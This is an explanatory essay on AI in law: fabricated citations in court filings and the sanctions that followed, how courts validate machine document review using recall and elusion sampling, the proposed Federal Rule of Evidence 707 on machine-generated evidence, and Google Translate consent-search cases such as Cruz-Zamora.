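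A newer test, reported by the testing company Vals AI in October 2025, compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with a group of lawyers working without AI on about 200 US legal research questions. The software answered about 80% of the questions accurately, compared with 71% for the lawyers. The test did not include the two dominant legal publishers' products.

These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not the rate of fabricated citations, which is the *p* that the lawyer needs. They also predate the models that lawyers use in late 2026, which are probably more accurate. The Vals result still weakens the argument that lawyers should check every citation because they research better than machines. A better defence, which doesn't depend on who makes more mistakes, is that looking up a citation takes little effort and the lawyer can be held accountable.

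### Larger fines and judges' own mistakes

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false content. The database covers many countries and had more than 1,200 entries by spring 2026.

The other counts are smaller because they cover less. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. In November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Bureau used published judgments and included other problems with AI, such as AI-generated witness statements. In one of the 25, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied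 on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Some penalties now far exceed the one in *Mata*. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two American law firms had to pay about $31,000 after filing a brief in which roughly a third of the citations were wrong. The lawyers had used specialist legal products as well as a general chatbot. The retired judge handling the dispute admitted that the cited cases had partly persuaded him until he looked them up. In decisions from late 2025 and early 2026, a federal court in Oregon imposed about $110,000 in fines and costs in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

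Judges have made the same mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeal court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two fictitious cases. Two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts, they said, had gone out before the usual checks. A judge's errors are more dangerous than a lawyer's because people must obey a court order, other lawyers may cite it, and no opponent reviews the draft before it takes effect.

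### Whether the penalties have worked

The number of known cases has kept rising despite the fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case instead of fining them, because she thought fines and public embarrassment had failed to deter others. Cases have also continued in England since *Ayinde*. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. A ban on chatbots would not have prevented the error, because lawyers can now come across AI-generated text without choosing to use an AI tool.

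Penalties may be having an effect even if the count of cases is rising. The count depends on how many people use AI, how often they file its mistakes, and how often somebody notices and a court mentions the mistake in a published decision. If people use AI for three times as many filings and the share of those filings with a fabricated citation halves, the count still rises by half, but without penalties it might have tripled.

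Most of the British cases in 2026 involved people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals, according to the same Guardian report. Threats to a lawyer's career can't deter these people. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that both lawyers and people representing themselves were most often using chatbots when they filed false material. A fairer test of the penalties would look only at lawyers and compare the number caught with the number who use AI.

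The databases also miss fabricated citations that nobody looked up. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers apparently didn't notice the fake quotations until the court raised them, which is partly why the court refused to make the other lawyer pay their costs. Misused real cases are probably harder to notice and so less likely to be counted.

Some entries may not belong in the databases. Newsroom America points out that a different tracker, by Axis Intelligence, listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident although the court had not established that AI was involved. Ayinde's barrister also denied using AI, and the court never determined which of the two explanations it considered possible was true. The databases are good evidence that the problem is widespread, and of the forms it takes, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

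A court could measure the rate of fabricated citations at little cost by drawing 500 filings at random each year, looking up every citation, and recording whether a lawyer or a self-represented person filed each document. Repeating this for a few years would show whether fabricated citations were becoming rarer among lawyers, regardless of changes in the number of sanctions.

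## Litigation documents: machine sorting accepted on a measured sample

A lawyer has to read every case she cites, but in the same lawsuit she may leave most of her client's documents unread. Before trial, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, including those that damage its own case. American lawyers call this discovery, and English lawyers call it disclosure. Email has made the collections enormous. In *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), the backup tapes held more than 17.6 million files, and 3.1 million were left after software removed the duplicates.

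Lawyers in many large cases now use technology-assisted review. In its classic form, they mark each document in a sample as relevant or not, and a program learns to predict their decisions and sorts the rest. Lawyers often read the documents it selects, but nobody reads most of the ones it discards.

The software only decides whether each document should be handed over or left out. This is a narrower task than translating a discharge sheet or drafting a brief, because the software writes no text for anyone to rely on. Courts have accepted these decisions since 2012 without requiring a person to check each one. They ask for a reasonable process, which usually includes checking a random sample.

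### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Lawyers used to search large collections by keyword, and they had little idea how much they were missing. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program on just under 40,000 documents that lawyers needed to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals revised their searches until the lawyer who wrote the request stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning the lawyer believed the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

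The researchers then took random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved, and the lawyers judged their relevance without knowing where they came from. On the 40 requests measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. This is an upper estimate, because the researchers sampled only where they expected to find many missed documents.

A keyword search depends on guessing the words other people used. Someone who searches for "accident" will miss a memo about "Tuesday's unfortunate event". The lawyers didn't notice that the searches had missed relevant documents because they never saw those documents, and 79% of the ones they received were relevant. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents on average, compared with the paralegals' 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

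The experiment tested word searches, not software that learns from examples, so it isn't evidence that technology-assisted review works. It does show that people can't tell how much a search has missed without checking the documents it left out.

### Measuring what the software missed

Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of the collection's relevant documents that the search finds. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had good precision and mistook it for good recall. The elusion rate is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the discards to estimate this rate.

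Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 documents and the software selects 60,000, of which 48,000 turn out to be relevant. Precision is 48,000 ÷ 60,000, or 80%. The company's lawyers then read 1,500 of the 940,000 discarded documents, chosen at random, and find 9 relevant ones. The calculation has three steps:

- The elusion rate is 9 ÷ 1,500 = 0.6%.
- The software therefore missed about 0.006 × 940,000 = 5,640 relevant documents.
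- Recall is 48,000 ÷ (48,000 + 5,640), or about 89%.

An estimate based on nine documents is imprecise. At 95% confidence, the true elusion rate is between about 0.27% and 1.14%. The software may therefore have missed between 2,600 and 10,700 documents, which puts recall between roughly 82% and 95%. That range is precise enough for many lawsuits, and accepting it spares the company from reading another 938,500 documents.

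The elusion rate can be misleading by itself. If 1% of a collection is relevant and a company hands over nothing, its elusion rate is only 1%, but its recall is zero. In the example above, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 28,200 missed documents and recall of only 63%.

Litigants therefore have reason to contest the choice of measure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 dispute summarised by the law firm Sidley, the two sides disagreed about whether to use recall or elusion, and about how large the sample should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which by the standard formula means reading about 3,400 documents. OpenAI wanted 95% confidence with a margin of 5 points, which means reading about 380.

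### What people achieve by reading everything

Whether 89% is good depends on how well human reviewers do. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) estimated this from a 2009 research exercise hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents relevant to an invented lawsuit. Law students and professional document reviewers judged samples from the same collection. If a team disagreed with a reviewer, a senior lawyer decided who was right.

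The article compares two of the teams with the human reviewers on five requests:

| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall: machine-assisted | Recall: manual | Precision: machine-assisted | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
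| 207 | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The machine-assisted teams were more precise on every request, usually by a wide margin. The evidence for better recall is weaker. Their higher average comes almost entirely from two requests, the manual reviewers did better on two others, and the overall difference is not statistically significant. Cormack also belonged to the University of Waterloo team that handled four of the five requests. The article supports its title's cautious claim that software *can* do better, but it doesn't show what an ordinary law firm would achieve.

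The evidence also supports only part of what courts now allow. The Waterloo team read an average of about 14,400 documents per request, less than 2% of the collection, and handed over only documents it had read. Its results support leaving the discarded documents unread, but the team did not test releasing the selected documents without reading them.

Perfect recall may not be a meaningful target, because people disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees in which pairs of assessors judged the same documents. The two agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant.

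### How judges came to accept the method

Peck (2012) gave machine sorting its first judicial approval in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, a New York case in which five women sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million documents to search. The plaintiffs disputed how MSL planned to use the software, though they didn't object to it in principle.

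Under the plan, senior lawyers would train the software on a random sample of 2,399 documents and on others they found by keyword. The software would score every document from 0 to 100, and the lawyers would correct it over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. They would then read another 2,399 documents from the discarded pile to check for any that were highly relevant. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every unprivileged document it read at each stage, including the irrelevant ones.

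Peck rejected MSL's proposal to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, which the company expected to cost 200,000 dollars at 5 dollars each. He called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents had scored just below the cut-off. But he didn't expect MSL to find everything. He told the parties that "it's not going to be perfect" and that the aim was to do significantly better than the alternatives for much less money. Reading all three million documents at the same price would have cost 15 million dollars.

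In 2015 the same judge, Peck, wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that "it is now black letter law" that courts will let a party use the method if it wants to (quoted in Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). In the third ruling, *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he declined to force the city to use it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains that this left the choice of method to the party producing the documents. The best-known American rulings therefore all come from one judge, who had published an article in favour of the technology before any of these cases. Other judges have since followed them.

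An English court first approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho* in 2016, in a dispute over tens of millions of pounds. English rules require a "reasonable search", which depends on the number of documents, the complexity of the case, the expense, and the importance of what the search is likely to find. The judge, Matthews, found "no factors of any weight pointing in the opposite direction", according to eDiscovery Law's *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016). The parties had already agreed on the method, which made his decision easier. An unreasonable search can be expensive, and Matthews quoted an earlier judgment about a company that had to repeat its search at an extra cost of around £2 million.

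When American lawyers respond to a request for documents, they certify under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Rule 11 uses almost the same words for court filings. The duties differ in practice because a lawyer can reasonably be expected to look up all 20 citations in a filing, but not to read all of three million emails.

### The recall that courts accept

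No rule sets a minimum recall. The most detailed guide is a validation protocol that Gilbert (2018) ordered in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a group of competition cases. The protocol specifies the sample size and who must read the sample. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512, by contrast, gave no sample size when it allowed lawyers to check only some of a tool's contract summaries.

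Once a party believes that it has found substantially everything, it draws 3,000 documents at random: 500 that it marked relevant, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded unread. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing where each came from or how it was marked before. The party then gives its opponent the results and a recall estimate. It must also hand over any relevant documents in the sample that it had missed, except privileged ones. If the sample suggests that many important documents remain among those rejected or excluded, the party continues the search and tests it again.

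The recall estimate counts relevant documents that people wrongly rejected as well as those the software excluded. A party that has people read every document must take the same test, using a sample of 2,500 documents that they rejected. This is fairer than the hospital rule, under which a qualified translator's work counts as good enough without being measured.

Under Gilbert's order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. Grossman, who had co-written the 2011 comparison, oversaw the process as the court-appointed special master. The range is close to the recall her machine-assisted teams achieved.

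More recently, Uber aimed to find 75% of the relevant documents in a lawsuit brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC asked for 85%. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the judge refused the FTC's request in July 2026 because the deadline for handing over the documents was only 11 days away, so his ruling doesn't establish that 75% is enough. In the earlier example, which had about 53,640 relevant documents, a 75% target would let the company miss roughly 13,400.

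These percentages can also overstate how much a party has found. Companies often use keywords to shrink the collection before the software sorts it, a step that Blair and Maron found very unreliable. The test covers only the documents that remain, and Gilbert's protocol assumes that this smaller collection is adequate. If the keywords remove a fifth of the relevant documents and the software finds 75% of the rest, the reported recall is 75% but the true figure is 60%.

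### Clawback orders for privileged documents

A party can also release a document it had a right to withhold. The most serious case is a confidential exchange with its own lawyers, which is normally privileged. Releasing it by mistake can waive the privilege. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2010 West Virginia case in which the court treated a company's over-production of documents by more than 30% as one factor in finding a waiver.

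Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a judge can remove most of this risk in advance with a clawback order. If a party accidentally produces a privileged document, it keeps its privilege and can demand the document back. The protection extends to other federal and state cases, so an opponent in one of those cases can't argue that the disclosure waived the privilege.

A clawback order reduces *L*, the harm from a mistake, in the formula for when a check is worth doing. The error rate stays the same, but a less harmful mistake justifies less checking. However, the opposing lawyers may still have read the privileged document, and they can't forget it. The order also doesn't help with documents that are embarrassing but not privileged, or help the opposing party, who may never learn about a relevant document that the software discarded.

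### Language models as reviewers

The software in these early cases learned from lawyers' decisions about documents in the same lawsuit. With a language model, lawyers instead write instructions describing what is relevant, and the program compares each document with them, so it doesn't need a training sample.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional social networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn told them in May 2026 that it would use Relativity aiR, a program built on a language model, to make the final decision about which documents were relevant. LinkedIn would first narrow the collection to 204,444 documents with 25 keyword searches. People would check samples from each category the program assigned.

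The plaintiffs asked the court to prohibit the keyword searches, make LinkedIn run the program on the complete files of all 19 employees involved, and make it disclose the program's error rates. On June 30, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and she considered the cost of processing everything disproportionate. She described the program as a form of technology-assisted review, so the existing rules covered it.

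Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance. He has since retired as a judge and now writes for the law firm DLA Piper. But he also notes that the plaintiffs never challenged this use of the program, so Beeler didn't have to decide whether a language model should make those final decisions. A court could still rule differently if a party objected.

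A British tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal considered AI review neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks. But the tribunal doubted that language models could handle such a complex case, and declined to require or forbid their use.

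In another Californian case, *James v. Cerebras*, the parties negotiated much more detailed terms, which a judge approved on July 7, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that each side must identify the model and version it uses, disclose every instruction it gives the model, and send the other side any later changes within three business days. Each side must also sample the documents it discards, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. That limit would still allow recall as low as 63% in the example above, and even lower in a collection with fewer relevant documents.

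None of these rulings shows how accurately language models sort documents. LinkedIn didn't have to publish its results, and the 2011 comparison involved different software and much more human reading. But a party can measure missed documents by checking a sample of the discarded pile, and the method is the same whether a language model, an older classifier or law students did the sorting. The party doesn't have to understand why a program rejected a document.

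A sample works only if the person judging it applies the right definition of relevance. If a lawyer's instructions define relevance too narrowly, the model may leave out one kind of relevant document every time. If that lawyer then judges the sample by the same narrow definition, she will also mark those documents irrelevant and report excellent recall.

### Who gets to see the test

The party running the test usually benefits from a lenient result. A company that finds fewer damaging emails has a better chance of winning, and its own lawyers decide which documents count as relevant. Gilbert's protocol hides each document's origin from the lawyer judging it, so the lawyer can't as easily favour the first review, but that lawyer still works for the company. The opponent receives only the missed documents that this lawyer considers relevant.

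In *Schulte*, the plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of people checking the program. Beeler ruled that they first had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. The agreement governing the case required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such software. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that something was missing without seeing the documents LinkedIn had not handed over. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) credits LinkedIn's success to its process, including sampling and validation, but the plaintiffs never learned the results of that sampling, only that it was taking place.

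Two days later, a judge in the same court took a different approach in the FTC's case against Uber, which involved the older kind of software. Uber had marked only about 10% of the documents as relevant. It attributed this to broad keyword searches, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were too strict. The judge saw no way to settle this without data, and ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the software.

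A sample of 300 is enough to reveal a serious problem. If the reviewers had wrongly rejected 5% of the documents, the FTC would expect to find about 15 mistakes in the sample. If it found none, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. Because the FTC's own lawyers read the sample, this check can also catch a definition of relevance that is too narrow, which Uber's own test could not. In a 2025 case about sexual assaults on passengers, a judge had allowed Uber a similar check, letting it audit samples of the plaintiffs' decisions about their social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

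The simplest way to get this information is to negotiate for it at the start. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the LinkedIn plaintiffs with the parties in *Cerebras*, who had agreed to exchange much of what Beeler refused to order. Lawyers who advise companies may resist such terms. Berman and colleagues recommend telling the other side early about AI use but treating the instructions as confidential legal work. That is sensible for a company producing documents, but it keeps the other side from seeing the instructions, where a narrow definition would be easiest to spot.

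### The one document that decides the case

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a single email can decide a lawsuit. If the software in the example misses relevant documents at random, it has about an 11% chance of missing that email. The elusion test would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because a sample of 1,500 from the 940,000 discarded documents has only about a one in 630 chance of including the email.

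The misses may not be random either. An email that discusses the dispute openly is probably easy to classify, but one in which an executive writes "let's not put this in writing" may contain none of the words that make the others relevant. Peck's requirement that MSL look for highly relevant documents among the discards and Gilbert's attention to how important the missed ones are both address this problem, but neither helps if a rare document isn't in the sample.

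Having people read everything wouldn't solve it either. The manual reviewers in the 2011 comparison missed about 41% of the relevant documents on average, and the results give no evidence that they reliably caught the important ones. The same money is better spent searching separately for documents likely to be decisive. For instance, lawyers can read all the emails between the main people in the crucial weeks, regardless of their software scores.

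The opponent can also look for gaps, which a patient with a mistranslated discharge sheet can't do. Its lawyers can question witnesses under oath, compare the documents with copies from other sources, and notice when an email has no reply or a key employee's messages are missing. Under Beeler's ruling, they must find such a gap before they can ask for the error rates.

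## Machine output offered as evidence

A party at trial may want to use a machine's output as proof. A prosecutor might offer a face-recognition match, or an artist might offer a program's finding that a rival's painting closely resembles hers. Police might rely on an app's translation to show that a driver agreed to let them search his car. American judges are used to deciding whether a jury may hear a human expert, but they have less experience with software that does an expert's job. Federal rule-makers have spent more than three years considering whether such software needs its own rule.

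### Software without an expert

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show the judge that her testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The party must show that each of these is more likely true than not. If the judge lets the expert testify, the other side can cross-examine her in front of the jury.

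Rule 702 also covers an expert's use of AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party can even offer output without a witness by attaching a certificate that the record is authentic.

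Authenticity is a much easier test than reliability, because a party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. But one authenticity rule, Rule 901(b)(9), mentions accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review article, a memo written for the committee acknowledged that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The memo still advised against considering repeal, which could have affected simpler kinds of machine evidence.

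The hearsay rule doesn't help much either, because it covers only statements by people. It excludes many out-of-court statements because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a marker on a Google Earth satellite image wasn't hearsay because the program had placed it there from GPS coordinates. The rule therefore doesn't stop a judge from admitting a program's output, even though a program, unlike an absent witness, could never be cross-examined.

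### What Rule 707 would require

The committee's proposed solution was a new Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. In *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the rule applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. A judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", so a party would not have to prove that a thermometer was reliable.

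The rule exempted simple instruments but didn't define them. The plaintiffs' lawyers' association AAJ (2026) complained that the committee's example, a mercury thermometer, isn't a machine-generated device and is vastly different from a Google Maps search. It suggested giving judges more direction on judicial notice, which lets them accept facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. The committee's later draft replaces the exemption for instruments with one for such facts.

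Suppose that a prosecutor wants to show a jury a machine translation of a defendant's Somali text messages, without calling a translator. Courts generally expect a translator to qualify as an expert, so Rule 707 would probably apply. The translation would clearly help jurors who can't read Somali. The prosecutor would then have to establish three things, which the committee's draft note explains in some detail:

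- **Data.** She must give the program enough of the conversation to make sense of each message. The program's training data must also be representative of the people in the case. A program trained on Somali news articles might cope badly with slang between friends.
- **Method.** She needs evidence that the program translates Somali accurately, such as validation studies with a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the defence can get access to it.
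- **Application.** She must show that the program worked reliably on these messages. That means tests in similar circumstances, and records that let somebody else reproduce or audit the output.

Good results in another language would not be enough, given how much worse the Seattle hospital's program was in Somali than in Spanish.

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, illustrates the need for records. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot an investment question on three different computers and got three slightly different answers.

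The "more likely than not" standard applies to the claim that the method is reliable, so a program that is right 51% of the time wouldn't pass. But the draft sets no maximum error rate, and two judges could disagree about whether a 5% error rate is low.

Under the draft note, a judge should also usually exclude the output of a system whose results nobody can explain, unless an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. This exception is sensible because a good test of a translation program's output is stronger evidence of its reliability than a convincing explanation of how it works.

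### Support, objections and delay

By the time the comment period ended in February 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the case for the rule. The College endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony, and a party shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards for experts by using software instead. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

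The Justice Department disagreed because it believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). A judge can apply Rule 702's standards to software, but another judge can decline to because the rule's text is about witnesses. The Justice Department has an interest in the outcome because its prosecutors may want to offer this kind of evidence.

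Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Because the rule explains how to offer AI output without an expert, it could encourage parties to save the expert's fee. Testimony in a January hearing packet from U.S. Courts instead proposed applying the rule whether or not an expert testifies, since the software's weaknesses are the same either way.

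The committee preferred a redraft that addresses some of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in "exceptional circumstances". That should discourage parties from using software to avoid paying an expert, but it would also make AI evidence expensive for a poor defendant who wants to challenge the prosecution with it.

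Even then, the jury might never see the expert, because she could satisfy the judge before trial and the party could then present the output without her. The draft note acknowledges the concern that software can't be cross-examined, and suggests that the judge should consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. Jurors can't tell from a general warning whether this machine made a mistake about this defendant.

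On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment and to consult technology experts first. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, it scheduled an October symposium on whether this rule and a separate draft on deepfakes were needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to use the existing rules.

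### When an interpreter counts as a conduit

Courts have dealt with translated evidence for much longer than with machine output. Suppose a suspect speaks Farsi to an interpreter, who repeats her words in English to a police officer. At trial the officer testifies about what the suspect said, although he understood only the interpreter. The prosecution can generally use the suspect's own words against her. But if the court treats the English words as the interpreter's statement, the officer is repeating hearsay, and the defence may have a right to cross-examine the interpreter.

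In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a court can treat an interpreter as a mere "language conduit", so that the translated words count as the speaker's own. The judge decides this case by case, considering four factors:

- which side supplied the interpreter;
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort;
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill;
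- whether people's later actions fitted the words as translated.

Not all other courts accept this. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, held that a defendant had a constitutional right to cross-examine the interpreter whose English version of her words the government used. It still upheld her conviction because the law hadn't been clear enough for the trial judge's mistake to count as a plain error.

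Some of the *Nazemian* factors are much less useful when the interpreter is an app. An app has no motive to mislead, so even one that translates badly passes that test. The police usually choose the app, but that matters less than it would with a person who might favour them. An app has no professional qualifications, so the judge would need test results for the right version, language and kind of conversation. Later actions are still good evidence. If a driver opens the trunk after hearing a translated request to do so, he probably understood it.

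A prosecutor might not need the conduit doctrine. Under the reasoning in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, an app can't make a hearsay statement because it isn't a person, and a defendant's right to confront witnesses presumably doesn't extend to software either. The court would still have to consider whether the translation was accurate, but perhaps only under the weak authenticity test. A defendant in Florida could then have a right to question a certified interpreter but no equivalent right against a phone app, even if the app was less accurate.

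### Consent through Google Translate

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, Murguia (2018) had to decide whether a driver questioned through Google Translate had agreed to a search. At about three in the morning on September 21, 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud.

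Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal his money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude the drugs from evidence, saying he hadn't understood that Wolting was asking for permission.

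Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car". Translating back isn't a reliable test by itself, because the second translation can introduce its own mistake. But two professional interpreters also testified. One said the Spanish was literally correct but wasn't what Wolting meant to ask, and the other said a Spanish speaker wouldn't put the question quite that way.

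The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. Just before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora seemed to be reading aloud something about looking for a thing in front of the car. Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." One interpreter counted nine times during the stop when he said he didn't understand.

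Murguia couldn't tell whether Cruz-Zamora was giving permission or obeying what he took to be an order. Cruz-Zamora had stood by the road during the search without objecting, but Wolting had told him to stand there. Murguia therefore held that the government had not proved consent.

The government also argued that the court should admit the drugs because Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith. Courts sometimes admit illegally obtained evidence if an officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake, and the government said the mistake was Google's. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either.

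That is a fair point about the officer, but a human interpreter could have noticed Cruz-Zamora's confusion and explained the question. Murguia excluded the drugs. He accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but he saw asking for consent to an otherwise illegal search as different, especially when more reliable help was available. The opinion is less convincing on the last point, because Wolting had testified that he didn't know he could use a live translator.

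In its judgment, the court did not weigh some evidence that favored the government. If Cruz-Zamora did tell Wolting not to steal his money, he presumably knew that Wolting was about to look through the car. Wolting's gesture would have helped him understand. Neither point shows that he knew he could refuse, but both make a complete misunderstanding less likely.

### The same phrase, the opposite result

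A federal court in Texas had admitted similar evidence the year before, in *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), which Murguia discusses. An officer had used Google Translate to look up how to ask for a search, then said "Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The Texas judge agreed that the Spanish wasn't legally precise, but held that the officer had reasonably relied on the translation.

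Murguia distinguished the cases by what the drivers did. The Texas officer first asked in English while pointing to the trunk, and the driver opened it, whereas Cruz-Zamora did nothing as clear. The Texas court also hadn't examined how Google Translate worked, while Murguia had heard from two interpreters. *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, likewise treats the validity of the consent and the officer's good faith as separate questions.

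Both cases involved very old software. Google began using neural networks for English and Spanish in November 2016, so Wolting had an early version. The Texas case dates from 2016, and the officer probably used the cruder system that preceded it. A current program would be much more likely to choose the right verb, especially if the officer told it what he wanted. But better software wouldn't have shown which question Cruz-Zamora was answering or whether he knew he could say no. Saving the typed questions and their translations, as California's court app did, would have settled the first doubt.

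### An opponent with a reason to find the mistake

Cruz-Zamora had a strong reason to look for a translation error because the drug charges depended on the search. Two interpreters also had reason to examine the few lines of Spanish in his case far more closely than anyone examines an ordinary discharge sheet.

An opponent may also have a reason to exaggerate. In a 2005 Kansas case, *United States v. Zhang*, a Mandarin speaker argued that she hadn't understood an officer's request to look in her trunk, and an expert testified that her English was too poor for simple questions. But in a recorded call from jail, she had said that she gave the police permission and that opening the trunk was a mistake. The court upheld the search.

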